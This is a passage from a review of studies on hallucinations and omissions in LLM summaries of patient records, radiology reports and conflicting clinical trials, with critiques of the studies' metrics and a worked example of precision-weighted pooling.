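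Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan for the patient's care, probably because the usual next step for a condition is easy to predict without using the record, just as the words "may help lower" are easy to predict in a food summary. Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. Most errors seemed fairly harmless, with an average potential harm of 0.57 out of 7, but three scored 4 or more, which indicates possible permanent harm.

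The frequency of errors and the harm they could do need separate measures, because a wrong appointment time and a wrong drug each count as one error. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) proposes a method for summaries of consultations that combines a list of error types, a way to compare successive versions of a system, and a separate assessment of the harm an error could do.

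Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues, who evaluated a summary tool that the hospital software maker Epic built into a record system. They studied 706 summaries the tool wrote in a group of seven hospitals. They built an automatic detector that splits a summary into single facts and checks each one. They developed it on 30 of the summaries, compared it with doctors' judgements on five, and ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 facts.

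The detector agreed with the doctors on all but nine of the 295 facts in the five test summaries (96.95%). If it were wrong equally often elsewhere, the summaries' real error rate would be about 8.7% if every mistake were a false alarm and about 14.8% if every mistake were a missed error. Five summaries are too few to tell which figure is closer.

The tool also used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Notes often repeat one another, so the summaries may have lost less than 94% of the important facts, but the tool has no source for a fact that appears only in an unused note. When the tool summarised the same case twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

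### Why the rates differ

The Epic tool's 12% looks much better than GPT-4's 42%, but the first figure counts facts and the second counts summaries. If a summary contains n facts and each has an independent probability r of being wrong, the share of summaries with at least one error is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

The Epic summaries averaged about 60 facts. If 1% of facts were wrong, 45% of summaries (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) would contain at least one error. At 11.79%, nearly every summary would contain an error, and the average would be seven per summary. Errors tend to cluster, so the real share of affected summaries is probably lower. Even so, the Epic result is probably the worse of the two.

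The rates also depend on how strictly researchers treat inference, as the two rules compared in *Beyond Literal Summarization* showed. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, told their checker to reject any statement that required clinical reasoning or medical knowledge. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, were more lenient and accepted general advice, such as telling a patient to take medicines as prescribed, even if the record did not mention it.

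None of these rates shows whether an LLM does worse than a doctor. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in five London hospitals that compared 645 discharge summaries by GPT-4o mini with 649 by clinicians. Practising doctors checked the summaries against the full records. They scored 26.2% of the LLM's clinical summaries at 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. The LLM's summaries were also 22.2 percentage points more likely to be acceptable with few or no edits.

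These scores combine errors with omissions, so the LLM may have done better mainly because it left out less. Clinicians may also have included facts they knew but had never recorded, which a reviewer with only the record could mistake for errors. The doctors reviewed old cases, with a median stay of three days, rather than using the summaries at work. Still, GPT-4o mini is a small model by current standards, and it achieved these scores with a prompt that clinicians helped design.

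### Which errors doctors notice

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to read and sign an LLM's draft. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of this safeguard in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to either the usual discharge documents, assembled from templates, or drafts by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 with LLM drafts.

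Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly, so 16 of the 20 remaining errors were wrong expansions. These are easy to miss because they are real medical terms in plausible places. "MS", for instance, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate.

None of the final records for doctors contained a discrepancy that raters considered seriously consequential. With only 58 LLM drafts, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

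A system that copied source text exactly would avoid this mistake by leaving "MS" unchanged. But a parent reading the document might not know what "MS" meant, and explaining it requires interpreting the abbreviation, which is the step that went wrong here.

### Selecting text and then writing freely

Several designs for patient records select source text first. None of the studies compares free writing with constrained fusion from the same spans, as *Nutri-bullets* did. Piya and Beheshti came closest to isolating the selection step. Their system, AgenticSum, keeps a fixed share of a note's sentences and has a small Llama model write a draft from them. It then checks the draft for unsupported statements and has the model repair them.

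They tested the stages on hospital notes and on conversations between patients and doctors, using BLEU-2, a measure of word overlap with the reference:

| Version | Hospital notes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the full text | 7.17 | 8.10 |
| With sentence selection | 5.61 | 6.09 |
| With selection and repair | 7.85 | 8.92 |
| With a rule for when to stop repairing | 12.61 | 15.80 |

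Piya and Beheshti conclude that selection alone is not enough to control hallucinations. That may be right, but the test of the separate stages did not count hallucinations. The largest gain came from the last stage, which only determines whether to continue and never changes the text, so it is unclear what the scores reflect.

The selection method has a more basic problem. It scores each sentence by its attention weights A, averaged over the H parallel parts, or heads, of one network layer and the sentence's T tokens:

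β = (1 ÷ HT) × Σ A

In a standard Transformer, the weights from each token add up to 1, so the sum for any sentence is H × T and β is always 1. The published formula therefore does not distinguish important sentences from unimportant ones, although the code that produced the results may calculate something different.

People did prefer the complete system in an online survey, where 23 participants compared an ordinary LLM draft with the repaired version for each of three notes. They rated hallucination severity at an average of about 3.9 out of 5 for the drafts and 2.0 for the repaired versions. However, all three drafts were known to contain hallucinations, and only eight participants had a medical or doctoral degree. The result shows that the system can repair drafts that contain hallucinations, but not how often it would improve a typical draft.

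One of the published examples also shows that such repairs can leave serious omissions uncorrected. The note describes a man with major depression who had suicidal thoughts, with a plan, the night before. The system removed an invented history of car accidents and corrected a false statement that his examination was normal, but neither the draft nor the repaired summary mentions the suicidal thoughts. The detector checks only the statements in the summary, so it cannot detect omissions.

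#### A table of where to look

Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *LCDS*, select text by its place in the record. They took 500 records from 15 hospital departments, each with a doctor's discharge summary, and searched for the source of each part of the summary. This gave them a table of the documents and fields that doctors usually draw on.

Suppose the information on chemotherapy came from one field for two patients and from another field for a third. The table gives the first field a priority of 2/3 and the second 1/3. For a new patient, the system takes the text from the first field and uses the second only if the first is missing. An LLM then writes freely from this text, following department-specific rules that doctors can edit.

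On 150 records, medical experts and an LLM judge gave each summary a mark out of 100 for accuracy, completeness, standard form and usefulness combined:

| System | Experts | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a step-by-step prompt | 31.4 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o with LCDS | 52.6 | 54.8 |
| Small fine-tuned model with LCDS | 79.5 | 75.3 |

The improvement for GPT-4o is large, but it may come from the table, the department rules or both. Yuan and colleagues say the system significantly reduces hallucinations, but they did not count unsupported claims or omissions separately, so a better format alone could have raised the marks. They also did not test the small model without LCDS, so its score is weak evidence about the effect of extraction.

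The table could also cause omissions. If a nurse recorded a drug reaction in a field that doctors rarely use for discharge summaries, the system would not check that field as long as the usual one contained any text. Some rules also add follow-up medication advice from medical guidelines. This advice may be correct, but it does not summarize the record.

#### Filtering radiology reports

*A Modular Hybrid Transformer Framework for Trustworthy Radiology Report Summarization* (Pourgholamali, Patti and Aliberti, 2026) describes a system that uses the long findings section of a radiologist's report to write the "impression", a short section that gives the main conclusions. The system first selects important sentences from the findings, then removes words without clinical meaning but keeps words such as "no" and "possible". A fine-tuned BART model writes the impression from the remaining text.

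On held-out chest X-ray reports from a collection of 3,955, the system scored 58.19 on ROUGE-1, compared with 13.96 for a program that only copied sentences from the findings. Radiologists write impressions in a compressed style that copied sentences rarely match, so a large gain was likely whether or not the system's text was accurate.

Pourgholamali and colleagues also report fewer hallucinations, but their comparison cannot support that claim. The baseline only copies text, so a system that writes freely could at best equal it on hallucinations. The useful comparison would have been with BART working from the full findings, but their results do not include it. They acknowledge that they used no clinical measure of factual accuracy and no expert judges.

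In their own example, the copying program left out that the patient had no pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), while the hybrid system included it. But where the findings had "no definite consolidation" (consolidation is a sign of fluid or infection in the lung), the hybrid wrote that there was no consolidation, losing the uncertainty that the filter was supposed to preserve.

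### Filling a template with exact sentences

Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, give the writing model much less freedom. They entered a competition for systems that answer questions about a patient's hospital stay. In their system, an LLM selects the relevant sentences from the notes and, in a separate prompt, writes a template for the answer. A program then inserts the selected sentences into the template word for word. This resembles constrained fusion, except that the fixed pieces are whole sentences.

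The competition's organisers had people mark which sentences were essential to each answer. The template system cited 56.8% of the essential sentences, while the organisers' baseline, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, cited 21.9%. But only 48.1% of the sentences the template system cited were essential, compared with 71.6% for the baseline.

Nobody counted unsupported claims, so these scores do not show whether the design reduced them. The baseline scored higher on AlignScore, an automatic comparison with the reference answers (57.7 against 49.0). The two systems also used different LLMs, so copying may not account for all of the difference on a given measure, whichever system scored higher.

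The competition limited answers to 75 words, which a few whole sentences from a medical note can easily exceed. When an answer was too long, the LLM rewrote it, so the exact wording was no longer guaranteed. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the LLM could introduce an error in the template itself.

Their published example contains such an error. The question concerned an emergency operation on a ruptured aneurysm, a burst bulge in the body's main artery. The template began with the words that the operation "was performed due to" the items that followed. One item was a sentence copied exactly from the notes, reporting that the wound was healing well, which the template turned into a reason for the operation.

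### Deleting claims and adding source sentences

Nagar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *uMedSum*, reverse the usual order. An LLM writes freely first, and the system copies sentences from the source afterwards:

1. The LLM writes a draft. In the best version, GPT-4 identifies the important elements of the source before writing, and the prompt contains worked examples.
2. An entailment model checks each sentence of the draft against the source. The system keeps a sentence that is probably supported and deletes one that probably is not. It splits uncertain sentences into smaller facts and keeps only the ones with enough support.
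3. The system selects key sentences from the source and compares each one with the key phrases in what remains of the draft. If no phrase is similar enough, it treats the sentence as missing and copies it into the summary.

The order is sensible. A system that only deletes will cause omissions, and one that only adds will leave invented claims in place. Nagar and colleagues tested each step separately, with these results for GPT-4 on radiology reports:

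| Version | Entailment | SummaC | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| After deleting claims | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| After adding sentences | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| After both | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The first two scores are meant to measure faithfulness, while QuestEval is meant mainly to measure how much of the source's information the summary keeps. Deleting claims raised the entailment score, but the system chooses what to delete using the same kind of model that produces the score, so some increase was almost certain. SummaC rose most when the system added copied sentences and deleted nothing, which left every unsupported claim from the draft in place but made copied text a larger share of the summary.

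Two orthopaedic surgeons gave more independent evidence. They compared uMedSum's summaries of radiology reports about bones and joints with summaries by GPT-4 given an ordinary prompt and examples, without knowing which system had written each one. When neither surgeon found invented or missing information in either summary, they had no overall preference. In the difficult cases, they preferred uMedSum 46% of the time and the alternative 8%, and found both inadequate 23% of the time.

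The sample included at most 60 reports. The percentages for the difficult cases exactly match 13 cases, with six preferences for uMedSum and one for the alternative. A multiple of 13 would also fit, but the advantage may rest on very few reports. The two systems also used different prompts, so the deletion and copying steps may not account for all of uMedSum's advantage.

The automatic scores agreed poorly with the surgeons' preferences. The correlation was −0.17 for entailment, 0.15 for SummaC and 0.39 for QuestEval, though QuestEval's fell to 0.06 on the difficult cases. Nagar and colleagues point out that the entailment scores varied little between summaries, which makes their correlation hard to interpret. Even so, the 11.8% average improvement in faithfulness scores that Nagar and colleagues report is weaker evidence than the surgeons' judgements.

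In one example, the system made a summary faithful but almost useless. The chest X-ray report described a small pneumothorax and a feeding tube that had slipped and needed to go further in. GPT-4's draft summary wrongly stated that there was no pneumothorax and made two other claims that the report did not support. The system correctly deleted all three sentences, leaving only "Left basilar atelectasis", a partial collapse at the base of the left lung.

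The third step should have restored the missing findings. But the program found no key phrases in such a short text to compare with the source, so it treated the text as complete. A doctor who read only the summary would not learn about the pneumothorax or the tube. Nagar and colleagues suggest having the system add more source text when it has deleted much of the draft.

### Training and warnings without extraction

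Seethakantha and colleagues reduced unsupported claims without selecting source text first. Their models turned a hospital's account of a patient's stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. A detector marked doubtful passages in the draft, and the model revised them. The researchers then trained a model to write summaries more like the revised versions than the original drafts, so that it could write better ones without the detector.

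Two clinicians independently marked the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it, and the team resolved their disagreements. The table shows the total errors for each version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
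| Revised with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Trained on revised summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Training on revised summaries removed two-thirds of the unsupported claims but none of the contradicted ones. The numbers are small, but clinicians counted the errors, so this is more direct evidence than any of the extract-first studies on records provides. GPT-5 with an ordinary prompt made 36 errors, so a larger model alone did not solve the problem. The clinicians did not count omissions, though their average relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5 with the training.

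Fine-tuning on clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the errors, probably because those summaries, like the BBC introductions, include details missing from the model's input. The same training raised fluency ratings from 4.05 to 4.53 and coherence ratings from 3.83 to 4.43. The fine-tuned model's high overall marks in LCDS therefore call for caution, since a summary can read more like a doctor's and also contain more invented details.

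The improvement was less consistent with other models. The same method reduced the errors of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 26 to 13, but those of the small Gemma 3 only from 15 to 13. A single clinician counted the errors in those tests. Seethakantha and colleagues also note that the method depends on the detector, since a model can't learn from errors the detector misses.

Another approach leaves the summary unchanged and warns the reader about doubtful sentences. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, calculate these warnings from the attention weights that a model produces while writing. For each generated token t, their program, ClinTrace, averages the weights across the whole network and adds up the average weights a_t(i) on the tokens i of each source sentence s. The highest total is the token's score:

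c_t = max over s of Σ a_t(i), for all i in s

The source sentence with the highest total becomes the likely source of that token. A generated sentence cites the source sentences that enough of its tokens point to, and its score is based on the scores of those tokens. A low score means the model spread its attention over many places, which may mean it had no clear source.

They tested this on radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations, with Claude Opus 4.6 judging whether each generated sentence was fully supported. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a medical model, 61.7% of 3,000 sentences were fully supported. When the program withheld the lowest-scoring 20%, the share rose to 72.6% of the remaining sentences.

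Going by those percentages, about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were faulty, so most of the warnings were correct. But about 660 faulty sentences remained among the 2,400 that a doctor would see without a warning. With Qwen3-8B, a general model, the warnings were much less reliable, and withholding sentences raised the supported share only from 62.2% to about 65%.

ClinTrace was better at finding sources than at finding errors. Its citations for the medical model scored 97 out of 100 on radiology reports and 94 on conversations when compared with the sources Claude had identified. But when the medical model's citations exactly matched Claude's, only 63% of the sentences were fully supported. Yan and colleagues did not test whether doctors would use the citations to find the errors in the other 37%.

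## Studies that disagree: extracting findings and combining them by rule

Most of the errors in the summaries of patient records were individual false statements, which a reader can find by checking each statement against its source. That check is not enough when studies disagree. Suppose three small trials report that flaxseed lowers blood pressure and one large trial finds no change. An entailment model would label the sentence "flaxseed lowered blood pressure in three trials" as fully supported, and its KG(I) would be 100%. But most readers would conclude from it that flaxseed works. Mentioning the fourth trial helps only a little if the summary doesn't say that it was much larger than the others.

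### The evidence on balance

DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested whether models combine findings or only produce text that sounds as if they had. They define the combined finding of n studies as a weighted mean:

z = (1 ÷ n) × Σ α_j z_j, summed over all n studies

Here z_j is the finding of study j and α_j is its weight. A good summary should convey z. Ordinary training rewards a model for reproducing the words of the reference and has no separate term for z or for faithfulness.

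The medical data came from about 2,600 Cochrane reviews covering 16,500 trials. Each review has a written conclusion and a meta-analysis. RobotReviewer, the program that tagged trial abstracts for Wallace and colleagues, classified each summary as reporting a significant effect or not, and the researchers counted the summary's verdict as correct if it matched the meta-analysis.

In a second test, the researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials and removed enough trials from each to reverse the result of its meta-analysis. A model that combines findings should then reverse its verdict too. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the two possible verdicts, which limits the benefit of always choosing the more common one.

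| Writer | All trials | After removing trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 0.452 |
| Longformer Encoder-Decoder (LED) | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 0.533 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.487 | 0.464 |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 0.511 |
| Human reviewers | 0.577 | not tested |

GPT-4 did best when given all the trials, but did worse than PRIMERA when removing trials changed the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised some of the original conclusions in training, or that removing the trials with the strongest results makes the task harder.

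RobotReviewer's reading of the human summaries matched the meta-analysis in only 68.6% of cases. A program that always answered "no significant effect" would have been right just as often, because 31.4% of the results in the reviews used for this test were significant. The test therefore does not show that GPT-4 is better than Cochrane's reviewers.

The measure gets one of the published examples wrong. Cochrane's reviewers wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials shows that ibuprofen "appears to improve pain freedom" in children with migraine. The pooled result was significant, but RobotReviewer classified the summary as reporting no significant difference, perhaps because of the cautious wording. A measure like this penalises careful writers. GPT-4 tended to open with a strong, direct statement about the treatment, which DeYoung and colleagues think may explain its high score.

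### Changing the order

The order in which a model receives the trials should not affect its conclusion. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each set of trials 100 times and generated a summary for every order. For GPT-4, they used only ten orders for each of 100 sets to save money. For most models, the summaries reported a significant effect in some orders and not in others. GPT-4's verdict changed less often. Some changes may be in the wording rather than the verdict, since RobotReviewer can misread a cautious sentence.

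The researchers ran the same tests on film reviews, where their measure was more reliable. Its estimates for human summaries had a correlation of 0.836 with the percentage of critics who liked the film. The order of the reviews again affected the models' summaries. When the researchers removed favourable or unfavourable reviews, the summaries were slow to change and tended to jump from one extreme to the other. GPT-4's correlation with the critics fell from 0.900 with all the reviews to 0.677 with some removed.

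Input order still affects the summaries of a more recent model. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour, one neutral and one against. The summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. Ma did not test medical studies. A developer could reduce the risk of order effects there by summarising the same abstracts in several orders and comparing the results.

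### Choosing among drafts, or writing nothing

DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. The model writes five different drafts. RobotReviewer classifies each trial, and the majority classification becomes the expected verdict. The system then picks the most probable draft with that verdict. If no draft matches, the system gives no summary, which is often better than a misleading one about medical treatment.

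This raised LED's F1 from 0.490 to 0.625 and GPT-4's from 0.628 to 0.653. But GPT-4 gave no summary for 45% of the reviews, and the scores exclude reviews without a summary. Even when the researchers used the correct verdict from the meta-analysis to choose among GPT-4's five drafts, none matched it in 41% of cases, by RobotReviewer's classification.

The new scores are also a poor measure of the writing. The selection passes only summaries that match the majority verdict of the trials, so F1 now measures how often that majority agrees with the meta-analysis. A summary could pass and still contain the wrong dose or a made-up side effect. The majority vote gives a trial of 40 people the same weight as a trial of 4,000, even though the researchers define the target as a weighted mean.

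### Newer models

In the test by Polzak and colleagues, the best LLM, DeepSeek V3, chose the Cochrane reviewers' answer 62.4% of the time. It did so in 92% of cases when every study, taken alone, pointed to that answer, but in only 41% when none did. Reviewers can reach a conclusion that no single study supports when several trials are each too small to be convincing, or when they distrust the trials' methods.

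The contrast between 92% and 41% is probably exaggerated. DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study showed, so its misreadings affected which questions went into which group. Still, the LLMs as a group did worst when the reviewers had called an effect uncertain, and usually chose a more definite answer. Asking them to grade the evidence did not remove the problem.

Ha, Favre and Portet (2026), in *MedMeta*, asked LLMs to write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the original studies. A panel of three LLM judges scored the generated conclusions from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3.16 with the correct abstracts and 3.17 with abstracts retrieved from a collection of 25,000. With only the title and a prompt to reason in steps, it scored 2.90. The abstracts therefore added little to what the model could write from the title alone, even though the researchers had kept only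 meta-analyses whose conclusions seemed possible to infer from abstracts.

The researchers then reversed the factual claims in every abstract. Scores fell to about 1 because the models wrote conclusions that matched the false claims. Ha and colleagues call this a serious vulnerability, and it is one for someone who wants the truth, but the summaries faithfully reported what the sources stated. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, models instead erred by changing claims that conflicted with their training. A safer system would report the abstracts' findings and separately warn that they conflict with established knowledge.

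*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, which come from a harder task. Models were given the questions behind Cochrane reviews and could search the web, but not Cochrane's own pages. The September 2026 test covered seven models and 185 reviews. The score combines how many of a model's statements the Cochrane review supported with how many of the reviewers' points the model included. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest, at 0.411, and the next best model scored 0.324. On an earlier sample, the reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 under the same procedure.

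These scores depend on more than how well a model combines studies. A model could also fail to find the studies, and a true statement counted as unsupported if the review did not mention it. To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined 20 records of earlier models at work. In 18, the model had misjudged or misreported the evidence it found, for example by overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence. Only six had problems finding or choosing sources.

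In that earlier round, only 4.5% of the statements in GPT-5.1's conclusions contradicted the Cochrane review. But the conclusions were long, with about 53 statements each, so 81% of them contained at least one contradiction.

### Turning findings into a database

Shah and colleagues' system, Nutribullets Hybrid, extracts findings from the abstracts and compares them using fixed rules to reach an overall verdict before the writing model produces any text. It reduces each finding to a triple, such as (tart cherry juice, melatonin levels, increase), whereas the first Nutri-bullets system kept the source's own phrases. The triples from all the abstracts form a small database.

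A policy network then selects a few triples, much as the earlier system selected spans. When a summary covers several health issues, the network can also start a new list, which becomes a separate sentence.

Next, the system compares the selected triples with the rest of the database and chooses one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under-reported | The number of studies is below a threshold |
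| Population scoping | The count for specific populations is below a threshold |
| Contradiction | Two studies report different relations between the same two entities |
| Agreement | None of the other rules applies |

This step involves no training, so a person can read the rules, correct them or add new ones. That is an advantage over training a Transformer to learn how studies disagree from about 1,500 short summaries.

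The system randomly picks a human summary with the same verdict from the training data as a prototype for the new sentence. It places the selected entities after the prototype, with labelled gaps for the relations between them. BART, fine-tuned on the human summaries, then writes the sentence. The names of foods and conditions stay fixed, but BART words the relations itself, so it has more freedom than in the span-based system and less than an ordinary summariser.

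### Pears and cancer

The main example in the research uses four abstracts related to pears and cancer. The extraction programs turned them into five findings:

| Abstract | Food | Condition | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pears | Breast cancer | Unclear or insignificant |
| 2 | Fruit | Cancers | Unclear or insignificant |
| 2 | Pears | Breast cancer | Decreases |
| 3 | Pears | Ovarian cancer | Unclear or insignificant |
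| 4 | Pears | Ovarian cancer | Controls |

The network selected the findings that pears decrease breast cancer and that they control ovarian cancer. A summary based on those two findings alone would have made pears sound protective. But abstracts 1 and 2 give different relations between pears and breast cancer, as do abstracts 3 and 4 for ovarian cancer, so the system chose "contradiction". The prototype was a summary about kale that ended with the statement that the human evidence was mixed.

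The system wrote that studies disagreed about how pears affect ovarian cancer and the symptoms of breast cancer, and added, "Human studies on its proposed effects are needed." The rule prevented a one-sided summary. A reader deciding whether to eat pears to avoid cancer most needs to know that the studies disagree.

The details are much less reliable. The passages that Shah and colleagues quote from the abstracts concern flavonoids, fruit and vegetables. None of them mentions pears, and the word first appears in the database. One passage reports that women who consumed large amounts of flavonols and flavones had a lower risk of breast cancer. Pears contain flavonols, but a finding about women with a high intake from all foods does not show that pears lower the risk.

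The "unclear" findings also look doubtful. The passages from abstracts 1 and 3 state that earlier studies had produced inconsistent or conflicting results. Abstracts often open with such a sentence to justify a new study. If that is the case here, the system has compared one study's result with another study's introduction.

BART then added its own errors. It referred to symptoms of breast cancer, although the quoted passages concern risk. Its call for human studies is also odd, because at least some of the evidence already comes from studies of women. That sentence resembles the stock endings of many health summaries, and fixing the entities did not prevent it.

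### What the scores show

On summaries of one food and one health issue, Shah and colleagues compared the system with several others, including the Transformer that wrote the walnut sentence. Three people rated relevance and fluency from 1 to 4:

| System | KG(I) | KG(G) | Correct verdict | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 1.93 | 1.89 |
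| GraphWriter | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 2.76 |
| Entity-based generator | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 2.03 | 3.43 |
| Transformer | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 2.66 | 3.76 |
| Nutribullets Hybrid | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 3.03 | 3.46 |

The hybrid was less fluent than the Transformer but did better on every measure of content. The raters did not score faithfulness, so the evidence for it is KG(I), which relies on the same kind of tagging programs as the hybrid. On summaries covering several issues, the hybrid's KG(I) was 0.90 and the Transformer's was 0.73, even though the hybrid had to group the findings by issue and the other systems received them already grouped.

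The score for correct verdicts needs more caution. The researchers identified a summary's verdict by searching for stock phrases. They counted "evidence is mixed" or "conflicting" as contradiction, and "more research is needed" as under-reported. The hybrid can get such a phrase from its prototype, which it chose because a human summary with the same verdict contained one. A system that wrote "two trials found a benefit and three did not" would have expressed the disagreement more clearly but failed this test.

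The correct answer was a judgment about the input studies, and it seems to have come from the same rules that the hybrid uses. If so, the 0.89 mostly shows that BART kept the prototype's message when it changed the subject from kale to pears. It does not show that the rules judged the evidence correctly.

Shah and colleagues also tested whether the hybrid system could update an old summary when new studies arrived. It extracts the findings from the old summary, compares them with the new ones and writes a summary from both. In one version of the test, the researchers added artificial results that contradicted the original studies. The hybrid gave the correct verdict in 76% of cases, compared with 50% for the three next-best systems and 46% for the Transformer. Updating suits this design because a new study only adds rows to the database. But the stock phrases determined these scores too,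 and real contradictions are rarely as clear as inserted ones.

### How extraction errors become false verdicts

The rules are simple enough to apply perfectly, so most errors come from other parts of the system. The program that tags foods, nutrients and conditions had an F1 of 0.79, and the program that labels the relation between them was right 69% of the time.

A contradiction depends on two relations. If the program labels each one correctly with a probability of 0.69, and its errors are independent, the probability that both are correct is:

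0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48

A wrong label can make two conflicting studies look alike, or make two studies that agree appear to conflict. For example, if two studies both found that flaxseed lowers cholesterol, but the program labels one of them "unclear", the system reports a conflict.

Shah and colleagues checked the system's verdicts by hand on 179 sets of abstracts. The system was right 78% of the time overall, but only 56% for contradictions and 52% for population scoping. They attribute the mistakes about contradictions to the extraction programs. Most of the population errors involved review articles, which discuss many earlier studies and often do not mention a particular population.

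The researchers consider 78% acceptable for such simple rules. But contradictions are the main reason for having the rules, and the system handled them correctly only slightly more than half the time. If the verdict is wrong, even a writing model that follows its instructions perfectly will produce a wrong summary, and it will sound as measured as a correct one.

Current LLMs would probably label relations much better than these programs did, given that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely hallucinated when they extracted facts from biomedical papers. A relation accuracy of 95% would raise the chance that both labels are correct from 48% to 90%, but any errors in the rules for combining findings would remain.

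### Counting studies and weighing them

The contradiction rule treats "decreases" and "unclear or insignificant" as conflicting findings, but often they don't conflict. A small trial may find the same effect as a large one and still fail to reach significance because it had too few participants.

A basic meta-analysis avoids this by giving each trial a weight based on its precision. If trial i found an effect x_i with a standard error of SE_i, the pooled effect is:

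x = Σ w_i x_i ÷ Σ w_i, where w_i = 1 ÷ SE_i²

The standard error of the pooled effect is 1 ÷ √(Σ w_i). Larger trials usually have smaller standard errors, so they get more weight. An effect is significant by the usual standard if it is at least about twice its standard error.

The next table applies this to three invented sets of trials. The effects are falls in blood pressure in mmHg, with standard errors in brackets. The third set is the flaxseed example, which has three small trials and one large one.

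| Trials | Majority of trials | Rule in Nutribullets Hybrid | Pooled effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (1) and 4 (5) | Tie | Contradiction | 4.0 (1.0), significant |
| 4 (2.5), 4 (2.5) and 4 (2.5) | No significant effect | No contradiction, all "unclear" | 4.0 (1.4), significant |
| 9 (4), 9 (4), 9 (4) and 0 (1) | Significant effect | Contradiction | 1.4 (0.9), not significant |

In the first set, the trials found exactly the same effect, but the rule classifies them as conflicting. In the second, no trial is convincing alone, but their combined result is. Both a majority vote and a summary that faithfully reported each trial's conclusion would get this wrong. In the third, the large trial has more than five times the combined weight of the three small ones.

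The contradiction rule does best on the third set, because telling readers that the studies conflict is more helpful than announcing a benefit. However, it does not explain why one of the studies deserves more trust. Pooling is not always right either. A meta-analyst would want to know why the large trial differed so much from the others, and might not combine them if they used different doses or kinds of patients.

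A large trial with poor methods can also give a precise but wrong answer. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that weights claims by the type of study behind them. An LLM scores how well an abstract reports its methods and results, from 0 to 1, and the system multiplies this score by a weight for the study's design. Meta-analyses have a weight of 1 and expert opinion has a weight of 0.25. An opinion piece that scores 0.9 therefore drops to 0.225, below a meta-analysis that scores 0.6.

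These weights prevent a study from outranking a randomised trial just because it is worded confidently. But weighting by study design does not distinguish a trial of 40 people from one of 4,000, so it would not resolve the flaxseed example.

To weigh trials by precision, a program would have to extract each trial's effect and its standard error, or the numbers needed to calculate them. The triples in Nutribullets Hybrid have no place for these, and abstracts often don't provide them. When choosing questions for their test, Polzak and colleagues most often rejected one because Cochrane's reviewers had pooled numbers that the trials' abstracts left out or described too vaguely.

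## How a summary made of genuine extracts can still mislead

Extracts can lose part of their meaning when they are taken out of context, and better rules for weighing trials would not fix this. Suppose an abstract reports in one sentence that a group took flaxseed, in the next that a second group took fish oil, and in a third, "It lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg." If a program copies only the first and third sentences, readers will think that flaxseed lowered blood pressure. Checking the quotations against the source would not catch the error, because both sentences appear there.

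Cutting an extract short can also distort a comparison. If "Blood pressure fell by 5 mmHg more than with placebo" is cut after "5 mmHg", the figure reads as the total fall rather than the difference from placebo.

### Five kinds of misleading extract

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often such problems occur in news summaries. They had 16 extractive programs summarise each of 100 articles from a standard collection. Two annotators labelled each of the 1,600 summaries, then resolved most of their disagreements together.

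| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "it" or "that" refers to something different in the summary | 3.9% |
| Incomplete reference | The summary does not make clear what the word refers to | 15.4% |
| Incorrect connection | A linking word or sentence fragment joins onto the wrong text | 1.1% |
| Incomplete connection | A word such as "but" has lost the statement it responds to | 10.7% |
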